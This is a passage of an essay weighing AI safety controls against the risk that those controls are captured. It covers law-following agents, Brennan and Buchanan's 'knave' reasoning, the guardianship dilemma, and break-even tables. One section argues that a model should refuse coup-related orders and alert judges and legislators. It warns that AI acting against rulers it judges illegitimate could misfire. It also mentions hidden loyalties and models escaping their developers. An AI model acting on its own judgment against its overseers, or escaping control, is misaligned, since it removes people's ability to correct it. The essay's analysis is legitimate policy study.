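Words like "illegitimate" give a model a lot of discretion. Cullen O'Keefe and three other legal scholars propose a more definite standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want AI agents to refuse to break a core set of laws, whoever gives the order, and governments to use only such agents in their most sensitive work. Otherwise, they warn, officials could use "AI henchmen" to commit crimes. The law has an advantage over a company's document because legislatures write it in public and courts settle disputes about its meaning.

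A law-following model would be a good obstacle to a general who sent tanks to the parliament, but a poor one to a president who removed checks by lawful steps. Forethought also points out that inserting a hidden loyalty may not be illegal, so developers need to forbid it separately. It adds that nobody knows what an AI should do when two authorities disagree about what the law is. A model probably needs to obey the law and also refuse a short list of lawful acts.

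The companies can change either kind. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models but not every specialised one, and the company can revise it. According to Forethought, staff at AI companies use "helpful-only" versions with few safeguards. An executive who wanted help with a coup could use one of those, or order a new model without the rule. Companies could make this harder by requiring several people to approve any change to the rule, publishing every change, and letting assessors test whether internal models follow it. A government could also demand a change, perhaps by calling a model's refusals ideological, so contracts should protect these rules from neutrality requirements.

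A model's resistance should have limits. An AI system that decided its rulers were illegitimate and acted against them would be doing what people who worry about losing control of AI fear most, and it might have misjudged them. But if most systems only refuse, they resemble Davidson's passive 90%, and a small group loyal to the plotters could still win. As a compromise, the model could refuse and immediately alert several people in different institutions, such as a judge and the leaders of both parties in the legislature. This early warning could let them challenge the plotters' announcement and tell soldiers and officials that others were also resisting.

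## How much risk of capture is worth accepting

Outside assessors, divided keys and models that refuse illegal orders all make capture harder, but none makes it impossible. Legislators who want protection from dangerous AI therefore have to decide how much risk of capture to accept in return. One answer is Hume's maxim that a constitution's designers should assume every man is a knave, and economists have worked out when that is a good answer.

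### Why the average official is a poor guide

James Buchanan, who had analysed voting rules with Tullock, defended Hume's maxim with another economist, Geoffrey Brennan, in 1983 and again in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter of a 1985 book. They compare a constitution to a contract with a builder. A customer who has to pay in advance will pick a builder with a good reputation, but the contract should still assume that the builder is a rogue, because its purpose is to protect the customer if he turns out to be one.

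To show how much weight the bad case deserves, Brennan and Buchanan imagine that half of all monopolists charge the most profitable price and half charge the competitive price out of public spirit. If those prices are $20 and $10, the average price is $15. In their model, the harm to the economy grows with the square of the overcharge, so a $10 overcharge does 100 units of harm and a $5 overcharge does 25. The average harm is therefore 50 units, twice the 25 calculated from the average price.

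An official's powers can work the same way. Suppose an honest official prevents 10 units of harm with each unit of power, a dishonest one does harm equal to five times the square of the power, and 20% of officials are dishonest. With four units of power, the expected gain is

0.8 × 40 − 0.2 × 80 = 16.

With eight units, it is

0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 320 = 0.

Doubling the power wipes out the gain, even though four officials in five are honest.

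Brennan and Buchanan add that power attracts people who want to exploit it. If a government auctioned a monopoly, someone who planned to charge the highest price would probably be among the top bidders, and they expect competition for political office to have similar results. If doubling the official's power also raised the chance of a dishonest official to 30%, the expected gain would fall from zero to −40.

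This reasoning supports leaning towards the worst case, but not planning only for it. In the monopoly example, the single price that gives the right estimate of harm is about $17, which is closer to $20 than the average price is, but still well below $20. Brennan and Buchanan also accept that strict rules sometimes stop well-meaning officials from doing good.

This argument applies less neatly to AI, because the benefits of a control may also grow faster than its power. An inspector who finds nine-tenths of the hidden computer clusters might prevent nothing if the dangerous system is in the last tenth. The harm from abuse may level off as power grows, since an official who can already ruin every AI company could do little more damage with a second way to ruin them.

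### Whether strict rules make people worse

The economist Bruno Frey (2002) objects in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* that laws based on distrust risk destroying the goodwill of citizens and politicians, and so can lead more people to behave like knaves. People may stop acting on their own sense of duty if they feel controlled, and may lose their good intentions if those go unrecognised.

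The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Bowles (2008), in *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, reports that after six centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, parents were late twice as often. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, but the lateness continued at the higher rate, according to the passage quoted in MindBlog's *Self interest versus 'moral sentiment' in economic policy* (2008). One explanation is that the fine turned lateness into something parents could buy, though Bowles accepts that there are others.

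A small fine could have the same effect on an AI developer. Engineers who now report every worrying incident because they think it is right might report only what the law requires once their company knows that the fine for a late report is at most $1 million.

Laboratory experiments suggest that the effect is real but often modest. Kosfeld and Falk (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, let one player set a minimum level of performance before another chose how much to do. Most players subject to a minimum did less than they would have without one. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. They also found a hidden cost, but it was usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum. The cost can disappear if the minimum binds both players, which is a reason to apply strict rules to an AI agency as well as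 to the companies it regulates.

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001), in *Trusting Constitutions*, looked for the effect in Swiss tax records from 1965, 1970 and 1978. The share of income that taxpayers hid was 7.7 percentage points below the average in cantons where citizens voted directly on many decisions, and 4 points above it in cantons that left most decisions to elected representatives. They controlled for differences in tax rates, fines and audits, but the cantons may have differed in other ways. The result is also better evidence for trusting citizens than for trusting officials, because a referendum lets voters overrule politicians.

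*In defense of knavish constitutions* (2023) replies that politics itself turns people into knaves, and that constitutions with firm constraints cultivate more virtue than those without them. Brennan and Buchanan give a possible reason. Honest people often behave selfishly to protect themselves from the selfish. In one of their examples, a mildly generous person cooperates only if they can expect about 90% of other people to do the same. Rules that restrain a dishonest few can therefore help everyone else stay honest.

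As a compromise, the philosopher Philip Pettit suggested first selecting people who are likely to behave well, then using rules that support their good motives, and keeping severe penalties for those who abuse their position. Routine safeguards suit this approach because when every official needs a second signature for every shutdown, each has little reason to take the requirement as an insult.

### When a strong guardian stays loyal

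A government needs an army that can defeat its enemies, but such an army may also be able to overthrow the government. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. Syria, for example, had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970. AI control mechanisms raise a similar problem, because a mechanism strong enough to stop every dangerous developer could also stop every opponent of whoever holds it.

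McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, point out that a general who seizes power still has to face the enemy. In their model, the general weighs the rewards of ruling against the risk of losing both fights. For example, suppose that:

- Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving the government is worth 0.25, and defeat is worth nothing.
- Attempting a coup costs the general 0.3, whether or not it succeeds.
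- The army has a strength of 4 and the government's guards have a strength of 1, so a coup succeeds with probability 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%.
- The army beats an enemy of strength T with probability 4 / (4 + T).

Against a weak enemy (T = 1), the army wins 80% of the time. Loyalty is worth 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 to the general, and a coup is worth 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.34, so the general attempts one. Against a strong enemy (T = 4), the army wins half the time. Loyalty is worth 0.125 and a coup 0.10, so the general stays loyal.

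A ruler who knows the enemy is weak can prevent the coup by cutting the army's strength to just under 2.2. The army will then beat the enemy about 69% of the time instead of 80%. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that rulers who know the size of the threat can always keep the army loyal, though sometimes by making it weaker than the threat requires.

The dilemma becomes serious when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does. If the ruler expects a strong enemy and provides an army of 4, but the general can see that the enemy is weak, the general will stage a coup. If the ruler wrongly expects a weak enemy and limits the army to 2.2, the general stays loyal but has only about a 35% chance of beating the strong enemy. Coups seem to be rarer during wars, when the ruler and the general can both see the threat, although soldiers at war also have fewer chances to plot.

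Developers and safety agencies usually know more about the danger of AI than legislators do. Legislators who overestimate the danger may create a power that its holder has no honest use for. A holder who understands that the danger is real is less tempted to exempt a friend's system, because that system could kill the holder too. But a captor who wrongly thinks the danger is exaggerated doesn't have this reason to hold back. Independent tests and public incident records reduce both problems by helping everyone reach similar estimates of the danger.

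McMahon and Slantchev also reject the idea that rulers are safer with incompetent generals. They expect rulers to hire able generals and limit their resources. After Iraq's war with Iran, Saddam Hussein kept or promoted at least 19 of his 27 senior commanders. One country is weak evidence, but the same approach makes sense for an AI agency. Legislators who fear capture should limit what the agency may do but still hire experts, because an agency that cannot recognise a dangerous model cannot protect the public from it.

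An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the ruler from an uprising. Similarly, inspectors who expect to work for an AI developer one day have little reason to confront it now.

### Weighing the two dangers

A control is worth building if it prevents more harm from AI than it adds through capture. The expected gain is

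chance of AI catastrophe × share prevented × loss from the catastrophe,

and the expected cost is

chance of capture × extra harm enabled × loss from lasting tyranny.

The extra harm is the captor's gain, measured as a share of the loss from tyranny.

The next table uses illustrative values. The chance of an AI catastrophe is set at 10%, with a loss of 100, and the chance of capture at 15%, with a possible loss of 60. The last column gives the chance of AI catastrophe at which each control would break even.

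| Control | Share prevented | Extra harm | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, hard to abuse | 20% | 10% | 2.0 | 0.90 | +1.10 | 4.5% |
| Strong, easy to abuse | 20% | 25% | 2.0 | 2.25 | −0.25 | 11.25% |
| Weaker, very hard to abuse | 15% | 5% | 1.5 | 0.45 | +1.05 | 3% |

Given these numbers, the strong control that is easy to abuse should not be built. The weaker control beats it unless the chance of an AI catastrophe is above 36%. The other two controls are almost equally good. The weaker one comes out ahead if the strong one's extra harm is actually 11% instead of 10%, and nobody can estimate extra harm that precisely.

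The share prevented has to allow for capture. If captors always switched the protection off, a 15% chance of capture would reduce a gain of 2.0 to 1.7. The sizes of the losses are also disputable. Someone who counts all the people who would never be born after an extinction will want to set that loss far above 100, but a tyranny that lasted just as long would also deserve a much higher figure.

Whether the risk is worth accepting can depend on how long the control stays in place. If the chance of capture is 3% a year, it is 5.9% over two years (1 − 0.97²) and 46% over twenty (1 − 0.97²⁰). For the strong control that is hard to abuse, the expected harm from capture is about 0.35 over two years and 2.7 over twenty. If the gain stays at 2.0 because most of the danger from AI comes early, the control does more harm than good after about 13 years. If the danger continues, so do the benefits, and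 keeping the control longer may be justified. Legislators should therefore have to vote again every few years on whether the danger still warrants the control.

### What is known about the inputs

Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and 3% among AI experts. A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers found a median of 5% for extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median rose to 10% when the question specified humans' inability to control AI as the cause, even though that is a narrower event. In December 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of extinction within thirty years at 10% to 20%.

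At 0.38%, none of the three controls in the table is worth building. The weaker of the two hard-to-abuse controls breaks even at 3%, and both are worthwhile at 5%. At 20%, even the easily abused control is better than nothing, though still the worst of the three.

All of these estimates predate the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The attack is a reason to raise the lowest figures, but it isn't enough to determine by how much. METR's low-risk finding for Anthropic's July models is weak evidence about more capable ones.

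The best figures on capture describe how often governments become more authoritarian. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005 and a record 50 in 2021. V-Dem, the research institute that produces the report, uses experts' judgements to score democracy from 0 to 1. A country counts as becoming more autocratic if its yearly declines on an index of electoral democracy add up to more than 0.1.

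Of those 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of the 28 no longer are. A declining democracy's chance of collapse can't be read off as 54%, because the list leaves out countries that recently recovered, such as South Korea, and countries where the decline ended in a stable autocracy, such as Russia and Türkiye. If the 15 collapses had happened over ten years among about 100 democracies, the rate would be roughly 1.5% a year. That is half the 3% used above, but a government can misuse a control without abolishing democracy.

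Successful coups are also uncommon. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 between 1919 and 2004, or about three a year worldwide. In 2025 soldiers took power in Madagascar and Guinea-Bissau, two of the 179 countries V-Dem classifies, or about 1%. The risk is probably much lower in rich democracies.

A worldwide average matters less than the record of the few countries that would hold the most important AI controls. Nord and colleagues class China as a closed autocracy, meaning it holds no multiparty elections for its top offices. They no longer class the United States as a liberal democracy. By their measure, Congress's checks on the president weakened by a third in 2025, while elections were largely unaffected. They have recorded only six larger one-year declines worldwide since 2000, five of them after military coups. The administration responds, as in the Slaughter case, that the president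 is accountable to voters.

Experts' judgements can be biased, perhaps by news coverage of democracy's decline. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng found little evidence of global democratic decline in more objective measures, such as how often governments lose elections, though they studied earlier years. The American figures also cover only 2025, so later data may change the conclusion.

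The extra harm is the least certain input because AI switches have no track record, but it is also the one designers can change most. They can build a switch that cannot single out a newspaper, for example, but they can do little about the chance of a coup.

### What would change each side's mind

Supporters of strong central control, such as MIRI, think the danger from AI is high and the extra harm from capture is low, and they expect people to recover from most tyrannies. Nord and colleagues' figures give some support to that last belief, since ten of the 18 countries that were becoming more democratic in 2025, including Brazil and Poland, were reversing an earlier decline. But none of those countries had an army or civil service run by AI, so their recoveries are weak evidence that people could recover from a ruler who had one.

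These supporters should raise their estimate of extra harm if an official used an AI control to silence a critic in a way police could not have. They should lower their estimate of the share prevented if inspectors missed many of the clusters that a friendly government had hidden as a test.

Opponents such as Howard, Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions would prevent only a small share of the harm from AI and would add a lot of harm themselves. They should give restrictions more credit if hospitals and power companies kept falling further behind attackers despite having good defensive AI, or if systems kept escaping from their developers before release. Experience with a narrow control could also reassure them about capture. The best evidence would be several years of public records, covering at least one change of government, in which outside experts found no improper shutdowns and no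 company spared a shutdown because it was favoured.

Buterin and others who want shared control take both dangers seriously but believe that having several keyholders can greatly reduce the extra harm with little loss of protection. That depends on the keyholders being hard to capture together and able to act quickly.

Governments could test both conditions before giving anyone a real key. They could simulate an escape without warning, give the proposed keyholders incomplete evidence, and measure how long the keyholders took to agree. A separate team could try to obtain enough keys through a single hacked supplier or a forged order from one president. If the keyholders took a week to agree, or the team obtained enough keys, supporters of shared control would have to redesign it or accept that it was worth much less than they had thought.
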